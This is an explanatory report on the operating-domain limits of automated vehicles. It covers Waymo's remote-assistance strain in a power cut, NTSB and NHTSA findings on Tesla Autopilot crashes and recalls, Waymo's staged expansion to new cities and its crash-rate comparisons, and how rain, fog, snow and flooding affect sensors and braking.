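| Power cut, slower answers | 20 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 600 |
| Power cut, more agents | 45 | 0.5 | 10 | about 0.5 | 38 |
| Power cut, fewer requests | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | about 0.5 | 10 |

Doubling the time per request triples the wait. Smith describes how this can happen in a jam, where robotaxis block each other and agents must free them in the right order. Approving a path for the third car in a line has no effect until the first car moves.

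Sharing a pool of agents between cities makes a local emergency easier to handle. The other 2,200 cars in a fleet of 3,000 would keep about 18 agents busy, leaving about 50 for the city without power, which is enough under these assumptions. Waymo's agents work from a shared pool, but the queue still grew, so requests must have been more frequent or slower to answer than in this example, or fewer agents must have been available and certified to answer them. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose its ratio of operators to cars or how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

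Road space also runs out. At 7 m each, 400 stopped cars fill 2.8 km of lane. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses contact with its remote staff can still find a place to pull over, but hundreds of cars doing so at once need hundreds of free spaces. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the December power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so losing contact is a realistic possibility. A fleet needs reserved parking spread across the city, away from fire stations and bus routes, and it cannot rely on depots alone if the same failure can close them.

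Waymo's main remedy corresponds to the last row of the table. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and its product director said at the March hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported. Internal alerts also warn staff when requests for remote assistance surge. Marking blackouts is probably better than doubling the staff for one bad evening, but it works only for dark signals and removes a check that Waymo had added out of caution. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it reduces the number of available cars when its remote staff are stretched. This works whatever the cause of the extra demand, if the company acts early enough.

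San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from April 2026, announced a narrower rule requiring companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The emergency-response provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). They would have spared the dispatcher her 53 minutes on the phone, but a company that answers quickly may still take a long time to move its car.

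Three days later, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). Several had to be towed, and Waymo said their batteries had died in the holiday traffic (KQED, *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, 2026). The December fix did not apply because the signals had power that night, and agents could not direct cars with dead batteries.

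## Systems that leave the driver to respect the limits

A robotaxi company has to build its limits into the vehicle, because nobody on board will enforce them. A Level 2 system has a supervising driver, so the carmaker has the cheaper option of printing the limits in the owner's manual and leaving the driver to obey them. SAE International's standard allows this.

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case of a system that leaves the driver to respect its limits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, has examined several Autopilot crashes. The NTSB can only recommend changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall.

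### Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a truck turned left across US Highway 27A near Williston, and a Tesla Model S drove under its trailer at 74 mph. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. Autopilot was on, and neither the car nor the driver braked, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

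Autopilot at that time combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla had not designed it to recognize crossing traffic, and other carmakers' emergency braking was not designed to either. Tesla addressed this in the owner's manual by stating that Autosteer was for freeways and highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". Almost nothing crosses the car's path on such roads.

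The board distinguishes hard constraints, which the car imposes, from soft ones, which the driver only reads about. Seat belt use was a hard constraint because Autopilot would not start unless the driver had buckled up. Road type was a soft one, even though the car could identify the road from its satellite position, map data and camera readings of speed signs. Earlier in the trip, on a two-lane road with no median, the software had capped the car at 5 mph over the speed limit. Highway 27A has four lanes and a median, so the software classed it as a "preferred" road and allowed up to 90 mph. But the highway has ordinary junctions instead of ramps, so Tesla's preferred category included a road outside the limit in its own manual.

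Autopilot ran for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1 percent. His last input, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, was to set the speed to 74 mph, and the car covered about 2.3 miles after that.

The board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. It asked six carmakers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the carmakers had done so. In a concurring statement, board member Christopher Hart pointed out that very few owners read the manual, and that one of its warnings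 allowed Autopilot on "highways", a term that arguably includes Highway 27A.

Tesla updated Autopilot that September to warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel and to disable Autosteer for a while after three warnings. Drivers could still switch Autosteer on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

### Delray Beach, Florida, 2019

Before sunrise on March 1, 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and across US Highway 441 in Delray Beach. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath. The crash again tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) notes that this five-mile stretch of the highway has about 34 intersections and private driveways, an average of one every 240 meters, or one every eight seconds at the car's speed.

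The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists as contributing causes Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a method for verifying such limits.

The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) describes how Tesla and NHTSA responded to the board's earlier recommendations. Tesla argued that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". NHTSA replied that it had no plans for a verification method and would use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". The board rated Tesla's response unacceptable and those of the other five carmakers acceptable.

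Tesla's reply is half right, because the driver decides when to switch on a Level 2 feature, but the manufacturer sets its domain. NHTSA's reply has a more serious flaw. Autopilot performed as designed at Williston, because Tesla had never designed it to stop for a crossing truck. A regulator that acts only when a system departs from its design will not act on a crash like that, and NHTSA had closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

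### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA opened a second investigation in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2024). Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because data were missing or the other driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types. The last column of the table below counts crashes the agency had found by spring 2024 among cars that already had the recall's software update.

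| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update installed |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver canceled the steering without meaning to | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes one in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, seven years after Williston, in which a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway with cross traffic. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure visibility, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for five seconds or more. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving.

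The agency's figures are counts, so they do not measure how often Autopilot crashes per mile. Tesla learns about crashes mostly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

According to Digital Dealer, Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to a voluntary recall of all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, describes Autosteer as "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when it runs with a separate city-streets feature. The remedy did not restrict Autosteer to those highways.

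NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy, one of which responds to off-highway use by making the attention checks stricter as the car approaches traffic controls. That change would have done little at Williston, where NHTSA had recorded an uncontrolled intersection, or at Delray Beach, where the stop sign faced the truck. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes broader checks whenever the feature runs outside controlled-access highways, which could help on such roads if they keep the driver attentive.

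The other parts enlarged the alerts, tightened monitoring just after activation and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The last part addressed drivers cancelling automatic steering by accident. A firm tug on the wheel had switched off the steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Drivers could now choose a setting in which the tug switched off both and the car slowed noticeably.

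In April 2024 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) includes "usage in environments the system is not designed for" in its scope. Besides the 20 new crashes, the agency was concerned that the new cancellation setting was off by default in recalled cars and that drivers could change it while driving. Its testers also found no difference in when the warnings began with the cabin camera covered or uncovered.

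Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, by the January 2026 filing in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Any remaining weakness is therefore in the update itself. In 2024, Fortune reported safety experts' view that NHTSA could impose a stronger remedy by making Tesla limit where Autopilot works.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving also steers on city streets, so crossing traffic is within its intended use. In customers' cars it still requires a supervising driver. The disputes over its limits concern weather and light.

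In October 2024, after four crashes in low visibility, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas. A separate inquiry from October 2025 concerns Teslas that ran red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. The Chinese news agency 新华社 (Xinhua) reports both in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

By July 2026 the visibility investigation had grown to cover about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. In *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (Kuai Keji) relays a report by the American site Electrek that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras in these crashes.

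NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by August 12, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for not answering. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing forward radar from its cars in 2021, and the agency suspects the document shows that the company knew what cameras alone would miss. Another concerns a 2024 change to the warning shown when the system is degraded, from red with a sound to yellow and silent.

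The investigation appeared to be still open on December 5, 2026, but the evidence for that is thin, a single article labeled as AI-generated. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) gives the same count of nine crashes and mentions neither a recall nor a closure.

The change to the warning bears on Tesla's claim that the driver determines the operating environment. A driver can see fog, but low sun can blind a camera while the driver, with the visor down, sees the road well. The driver can then learn only from the car's warning that the system has reached its limit. A quiet yellow message makes it harder for the driver to decide, as Tesla says they do, where the system should operate.

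### Hands-free systems on mapped highways

General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are also Level 2, but their hands-free modes start only on divided highways that the companies have mapped and approved. The first Super Cruise car, the 2018 Cadillac CT6, also had an infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head, as the NTSB noted in the Williston report. Autopilot at the time measured force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while reading a phone.

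Restricting a system to these highways keeps it away from nearly all crossing trucks, but not from stopped cars. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night on interstates in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Three people died, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Both cars were on roads that Ford had approved, so enforcing the road limit could not have prevented either crash.

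### Enforced limits or an attentive driver

The disagreement between Tesla and the board depends largely on how much attention people lose when they supervise. Let m be the probability that a person driving unaided fails to respond to a crossing truck, s the probability that a supervising driver fails to respond, and c the share of such trucks that the system handles by itself. A crash happens only if both the system and the driver fail, so the system makes the encounter safer only if (1 − c) × s is less than m, or equivalently if c is greater than 1 − m/s.

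Suppose an unaided driver fails once in 10,000 encounters and a supervising driver once in 2,000. The system then has to handle 80 percent of crossing trucks to break even. In 2016 Autopilot handled almost none, so any loss of attention made these encounters more dangerous. If supervising drivers were as attentive as unaided ones, even a system that handled no trucks would do no harm, and Tesla's position depends on something close to that level of attention.

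The board cites research showing that people are poor at passive monitoring, which counts against leaving the driver to respect the limits. NHTSA's crash data are weaker evidence on this point than they look, because they leave out drivers who noticed the truck and braked in time. Mileage with and without the system on each type of road would be better evidence. In 2024 the agency asked Tesla for mileage with Autopilot on and off.

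Hard limits also have drawbacks. Lane-keeping might save a drowsy driver on a long rural highway from drifting into a ditch, and the driver loses that protection if the feature is blocked there. Map errors can switch a feature off on a road where it is designed to work.

The most dangerous way to enforce a limit would be to cut the steering abruptly. NHTSA examined 55 of the crashes in which drivers had accidentally canceled Autosteer, and 43 happened within five seconds of the cancellation. A car that stopped steering at the end of a freeway would put its driver in the same danger.

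A limit on road type is easy to enforce gently because the map shows the boundary well ahead. At 70 mph, a warning one mile before the freeway ends gives the driver 51 seconds to take over, and the feature can stay off if a driver tries to switch it on at a rural crossroads. Fog and glare give less notice, so a system that enforces a visibility limit has to slow the car earlier and give a warning the driver can't miss.

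## Extending the domain city by city

A carmaker can widen the domain of a hands-free feature by approving more highways on its map, and an attentive driver will catch some of the map's errors. A robotaxi company adds whole cities, with nobody at the wheel to catch errors. Adding a city changes only the area row of the robotaxi's table, but the mix of junctions, cyclists, signs and weather that the other rows cover changes too.

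### The steps in a new city

Waymo follows the same procedure everywhere, which Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) outlines. Staff compare the software's driving in the new city with a baseline already proven elsewhere and look for local peculiarities. Engineers adjust the software where necessary, test the changes on the road and in simulation, and ship them in regular releases. Seen from the street, a launch has five steps, the first two of which overlap:

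1. Cars collect three-dimensional data on the streets for the map.
2. The cars drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel.
3. The specialist leaves, and the cars carry only employees.
4. Members of the public ride by invitation.
5. Anyone with the app can ride.

A specialist in the driver's seat can take over when the software misreads a local sign, so mistakes at that stage do little harm. But the company cannot properly test its fallbacks, such as pulling over or waiting for remote advice, until the seat is empty. Limiting rides to invited passengers does less to test the driving. Waymo explains the limit mainly as a way to keep the service running smoothly, but it also keeps the number of trips down while the company learns where passengers want to be picked up.

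A launch also requires formal approval. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo commits to applying the twelve criteria of its readiness review before it enters a new area, releases safety-relevant software or introduces a new vehicle. A steering committee and a safety board check that the remaining risk stays within targets set in advance.

### Denver

Waymo (2025) announced on September 2, 2025 that it would arrive in Denver that fall. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reports that residents began seeing the company's cars that month, some with a specialist in the driver's seat. This stage lasted about ten months and included a winter, which the company needed because its main cities get almost no snow.

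On July 8, 2026, Waymo (2026) said that its cars would soon drive in Denver without a specialist, at first for employees. By August 21, the cars had been carrying employees for more than a month, and many were driving empty. Waymo's map covered most of Denver and apparently part of Glendale, a small city that Denver surrounds. Public rides began on September 1, one day short of a year after Waymo's original announcement. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reports that the first riders were selected app users and that Waymo planned to add others on a rolling basis.

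The driverless stage before public rides therefore lasted between six and eight weeks. Earlier cities took longer over it, and also over the invitations.

| City | Driverless before public riders | Invited riders before everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 to 3 months | More than 5 months |
| Houston | 2 to 3 months | About 6 months |
| San Antonio | 2 to 3 months | Nearly 8 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | Under 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
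| Denver | 6 to 8 weeks | Not among the cities opened on October 14 |

Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas before it opened the service there to everyone on August 4. It opened service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14 (Waymo, 2026). The shorter stages may reflect experience, since the company reports finding fewer local peculiarities with each city, but it gives no figures. A count of the problems that specialists found in each city would let outsiders judge whether ten months was more than enough or barely enough.

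Denver also got a new vehicle. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) describes the launch as bringing its newest vehicle and next-generation driving system to more riders. Safety evidence from older cars in Phoenix therefore has to apply to both different streets and different equipment.

### From Phoenix to 14 cities

Waymo's public driverless service began in Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Expansion sped up in 2026, when Waymo opened service in four cities on a single day in February and in three more on September 1.

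Published counts of its areas disagree, mostly because they count different things.

| Date | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 10 | Metro areas with commercial service |
| July 8, 2026 | 11 | Areas already open to the public |
| September 1, 2026 | 14 | Cities with public driverless rides, including by invitation |
| September 1, 2026 | 15 | Robotaxi fleets |
| November 17, 2026 | 13 | Operating areas |

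The February figure comes from Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) and the July list from Quartz (2026). The count of 14 is Waymo's. *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver* (Herger, 2026) counts 15 fleets, probably because it includes Las Vegas. Waymo had already removed the specialists there but was carrying only employees and invited guests, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. The figure of 13 also comes from Waymo, as reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo may have grouped cities differently for that figure, so it does not show that the company left a city.

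Expansion abroad has started from the first step on the list. In August 2026, AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that Waymo would start mapping Munich within weeks and testing there with specialists at the wheel. Public driverless rides in London will probably start later than planned. Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* notes that technical or regulatory delays make them unlikely in 2026 for either Waymo or Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis.

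Waymo's crash record is difficult to compare with its rivals'. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Without mileage, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for its robotaxis, however large its service area. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which works for every company that files reports. But a company with twice as many crashes of every type as another would have the same mix, so the method cannot show which fleet is safer.

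### Roads, airports, hours and weather

A company can serve a whole city while keeping its cars off the freeways, then add freeways by repeating the steps it used to launch in the city. Waymo had served the public in Phoenix for about five years before it opened freeways to riders there, in Los Angeles and in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) bases the decision on millions of freeway miles driven with employees and guests, and KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that this stage lasted more than a year.

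It also repeats for that road type in each city. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, riders still couldn't use the city's freeways, and Waymo was about to start driverless testing on them, the last step before public trips. By November 17, riders could use freeways in five of the 13 operating areas, and that day Waymo was pausing all of them.

Airports are also added separately, partly because they require permits. Waymo served Phoenix's Sky Harbor for years, then added San José in November 2025 and San Antonio in October 2026. Between those two additions, it was testing driverless cars at Dallas Love Field. A permit alone would not make a car ready for an airport curb, where it must handle double-parked cars, luggage and hurried pedestrians.

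Operating hours and speed limits can also change independently of the other limits. Waymo runs around the clock in its established cities, while Drive Pilot in California is limited to daylight. The United Nations raised the speed limit for Level 3 lane-keeping without adding a new type of road. Weather needs its own validation, and restricting the service area cannot exclude snow. A summer launch in Denver lets Waymo postpone driverless operation in snow by a few months at most.

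These additions multiply, so 14 cities, surface streets and freeways, day and night, and dry, wet and snowy roads make 14 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 168 combinations. Waymo's crash record is strong for some combinations and nearly empty for others.

### Crash rates in different cities

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. It gets its own crash data from the reports it files with NHTSA. For humans, its researchers divide the number of vehicles in police crash records by the miles that passenger vehicles drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers would otherwise count only once, like a robotaxi's collision, even though both drivers' miles are included.

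The researchers adjust the human rate twice. They give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more frequent in dense areas. They also allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo acknowledges that this is a national estimate and that underreporting may differ between cities. Without the underreporting adjustment, the overall human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's reduction would still be 74 percent, down from 82.

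The table shows the results through June 2026.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

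Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate. Its highest is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 3.4 times for human drivers. Waymo's absolute rate is therefore probably a better first guess for a new city than its percentage reduction. If human drivers in a quieter city had 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo kept its overall rate of 0.67, the reduction would be 55 percent, with no change in how well the software drove.

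The rates based on fewer crashes are less certain. The overall rate is based on about 182 crashes and has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78. Atlanta's is based on about seven, and its interval runs from 0.33 to 1.67. Even the upper end is far below the human rate there, which is convincing evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but the interval is too wide to show much about whether Atlanta is harder for Waymo than Phoenix.

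Three years earlier, the whole record was as small as Atlanta's. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 7.14 million driverless miles through October 2023 with human benchmarks and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Over that distance, the driverless cars had about three injury crashes, and human drivers would have had 20. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a later peer-reviewed paper also by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

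This pattern held in the 2026 data. Waymo had 15 injury crashes of that type where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96 percent. The reduction was only 48 percent for front-to-rear crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A city where most crashes happen in stop-and-go traffic would probably see a smaller benefit.

Waymo's researchers produced those comparisons, but IIHS has independently examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of them over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. For injury crashes, IIHS found a rate 81 percent lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure. The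 San Francisco result shows how much a city's figure can depend on which crashes are counted.

### Forecasting a city with no crash record

An insurer has to price liability in a new city before any crashes have happened there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes weighting evidence from existing cities by their similarity to the new one. The paper uses data on 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, over an estimated 116 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

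Jang divides each city into hexagons about 460 meters across and describes each hexagon by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes. A small neural network uses these descriptions to score how similar two cities are, where 1 means identical. Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix, so the forecast for Denver draws mostly on those two cities.

The forecast for Denver is 0.98 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.20 to 3.94. The wide interval reflects how little four cities reveal about a fifth. The central figure looks far too low, since the four cities had between 2.90 and 10.15 crashes per million miles on the same measure. The forecast apparently leaves out the effect of the software version responsible for most of the crashes. In Jang's model, that version multiplies the rate by about six, and including it raises the forecast to roughly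 6, close to the four-city average of 5.59.

Snow is also missing, because the similarity score includes no weather and the wider model covers only rain and fog. Denver can therefore score as very similar to Phoenix in street layout and junctions despite having much snowier winters.

Jang also tested whether the similarity score improves predictions by forecasting each city's crashes from the other three. Assuming one crash rate for all cities gave very poor forecasts, mainly because Phoenix's rate is so much lower than the others. Allowing each city its own rate worked far better, but adding the similarity score brought no further improvement. Simulations suggested that detecting an improvement would take about twelve cities with around 40 crashes each, or about 7 million miles per city at the average rate. Waymo now operates in enough cities, but its public crash comparison covers only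 five of them.

### Rare conditions inside a good average

Even an exact average crash rate for Denver would not show how the cars perform in rare conditions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that closed lanes make up 0.02 percent of driving, or about 54,000 of Waymo's 271 million miles, and that the cars have 100 times their usual rate of injury crashes there. That rate would be 67 per million miles, about 18 times the human average, but it would add only three or four crashes to the 182. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, and the published reduction would still be 82 percent.

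Waymo discloses several such gaps. Its comparison excludes freeways because the cars have driven too few miles there, and it does not report deaths separately for the same reason. The cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall. These gaps don't weaken the results for ordinary streets, but a regulator in Denver cannot use the 82 percent figure to predict how the cars will drive on an icy freeway ramp.

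### Staged launches and fast-growing fleets

Expanding in stages limits the effects of unexpected problems. A problem that appears while two dozen cars are carrying employees affects a few people, and the company can stop in one city without stopping everywhere. Because Waymo had added freeways separately, it could withdraw them in November 2026 and keep its cars on city streets.

Staging is much worse at finding rare problems. If 24 cars each drive 150 miles a day for seven weeks, they cover about 176,000 miles, which gives them only a 16 percent chance of meeting a local hazard that turns up once in a million miles. If the fleet then grows to 300 cars, it will meet the hazard about every three weeks, with passengers aboard. The ten months with specialists add mileage, but the specialist may take over before anyone learns what the software would have done.

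Defenders of rapid growth reply that most hazards are not local. Waymo drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, so a once-in-a-million-miles situation came up about 17 times a month across the fleet, more times than in all its driverless driving through October 2023. A fix made after the first encounter can reach every city in the next release, so cars in Denver can benefit from what happened in Atlanta. This is an advantage over human drivers, who mostly learn from their own mistakes.

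But encountering these situations does not by itself show that the system can handle them. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of them would require 3,000 encounters without a failure. At 17 a month, that would take almost 15 years, and the company will have opened many more cities by then.

Launching in several cities at once also loses part of the benefit of staging. A company learns most from one city if it waits for the results before opening the next, but in February four cities opened on the same day. IIHS president David Harkey considers the present reporting system too weak to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously, so outsiders might not notice quickly if a new city did worse than the earlier ones.

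A better rule would tie each step to the hazardous conditions a company's cars had encountered rather than to the calendar. Before removing the specialists, the company would list those conditions, count how often its cars had met each one in any city, and exclude from the domain any with too few encounters until simulation or track tests had filled the gap. For Denver in September, the list would have started with snow. The rule would slow some launches, and it would not cover hazards nobody had listed.

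## Rain, floods, snow and fog

Snow would be first on Denver's list because a company can't exclude it by drawing a boundary on a map, and the same is true of rain, fog and floodwater. A company can leave freeways out of its domain for years, but bad weather comes to streets it has already approved, sometimes while passengers are on board. The sensors then detect obstacles later than usual, and the car needs more distance to stop.

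### What weather does to the sensors

Visibility is the distance over which light loses 95 percent of its brightness, so light that travels a distance d through fog with visibility V keeps a share of 0.05^(d/V). For a camera, d is the distance from the object to the lens. Lidar light travels to the object and back, so d is twice the distance to the object. Fog droplets are several times larger than the wavelength of lidar's infrared light and scatter it about as strongly as visible light. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, far larger than the droplets, and loses very little of its signal to fog.

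For a car 50 m ahead, these relationships give the following approximate values.

| Visibility | Contrast left for the camera | Returning light left for the lidar | Echo left for the radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86% | 74% | Nearly all |
| 200 m | 47% | 22% | Nearly all |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | Nearly all |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | More than 90% |

At the robotaxi's visibility limit of 200 m, its lidar receives less than a quarter of the usual light from a car 50 m ahead and a twentieth from a car 100 m ahead. A white van still reflects enough light to be detected, but a pedestrian in a dark coat may not. Droplets close to the robotaxi also reflect some of the laser light back, and the software has to avoid mistaking them for solid objects.

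Radar cannot simply replace the other sensors, because its resolution is coarse. It measures the distance and speed of objects quite well but has trouble separating a pedestrian from the parked car beside him. Heavy rain also weakens radar more than fog does, since raindrops are closer in size to its wavelength. Rain falling at 25 mm/h weakens the echo from a car 50 m ahead by roughly a fifth.

Drops on the sensor windows and spray from trucks often degrade cameras and lidar more than rain in the air does. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automatic cleaning system with heating elements that keeps the sensors clear.

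Standing water is harder to interpret. Its smooth surface reflects most of a laser pulse or radar wave away from the car, so a flooded lane can appear as a gap in the lidar and radar data, while the camera image may show a reflection of the sky. The gap is a useful sign of water, but none of the three sensors directly measures the water's depth.

### Grip and flotation

A car's shortest stopping distance, once its brakes are on, is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tire and road. The table applies this formula to a car traveling at 40 mph, using typical values of μ. The last column gives the speed from which the car could stop in 20 m, the distance it needs on a dry road at 40 mph.

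| Surface | Typical μ | Braking distance from 40 mph | Speed for a 20 m stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 20 m | 40 mph |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 33 m | 32 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 65 m | 22 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 163 m | 14 mph |

Slowing down compensates for lost grip if the software can estimate how much grip has been lost. A car can measure the available grip only when a wheel starts to slip, which is late to begin slowing down. Waymo's software also classifies the surface ahead as snow, slush, ice or normal road. The company gives no error rates, and clear ice on dark asphalt looks much like a wet road.

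Deep water also takes load off the tires. A car 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide displaces nearly 0.9 metric tons of water for every 10 cm of depth above its floor. If the car weighs 2.2 tons, 10 cm takes about 40 percent of the weight off its tires, and it floats at about 25 cm until water leaks in. With 15 cm of clearance under the floor, the car floats in a flood about 40 cm deep, and a current can push it sideways before then.

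### How an operator applies a weather limit

Weather limits are harder to enforce than limits on road type or speed, because rain can start after the passenger has boarded and flood one street while the next stays clear. There may also be no sensor to measure the most important conditions, such as water depth or grip on ice, so operators combine several imperfect sources of information.

A forecast gives hours or days of notice, which is enough to return cars to their depots, but it covers a whole region. Live readings are much more local. Each Waymo car shares the weather data it collects with the rest of the fleet in its city, so other cars can be diverted after one meets bad weather, but the first car still has to drive into it. Operators can also mark underpasses and creek crossings that flood on a map and close them to their cars when heavy rain is likely, but this only works at places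 already known to flood.

An operator can also rely on an official alert. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo cited the "critical severity" of a flash flood warning when it stopped service in San Francisco in December 2025. Such a warning has an advantage over a company's own judgment because an investigator can later check when it took effect. But it covers a wide area and gives little information about conditions on a particular street.

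The robotaxi's table does limit rain intensity, but intensity is a poor guide to flooding. Ten hours of rain at 2.4 mm/h would stay under the 2.5 mm/h limit, yet it would drop 240 cubic meters of water on a hectare of pavement. If all of it ran into an underpass with a flat floor of 600 square meters and a blocked drain, the water would be 40 cm deep, enough to float the car described above. The water would remain after the rain stopped, when every rain gauge would read zero.

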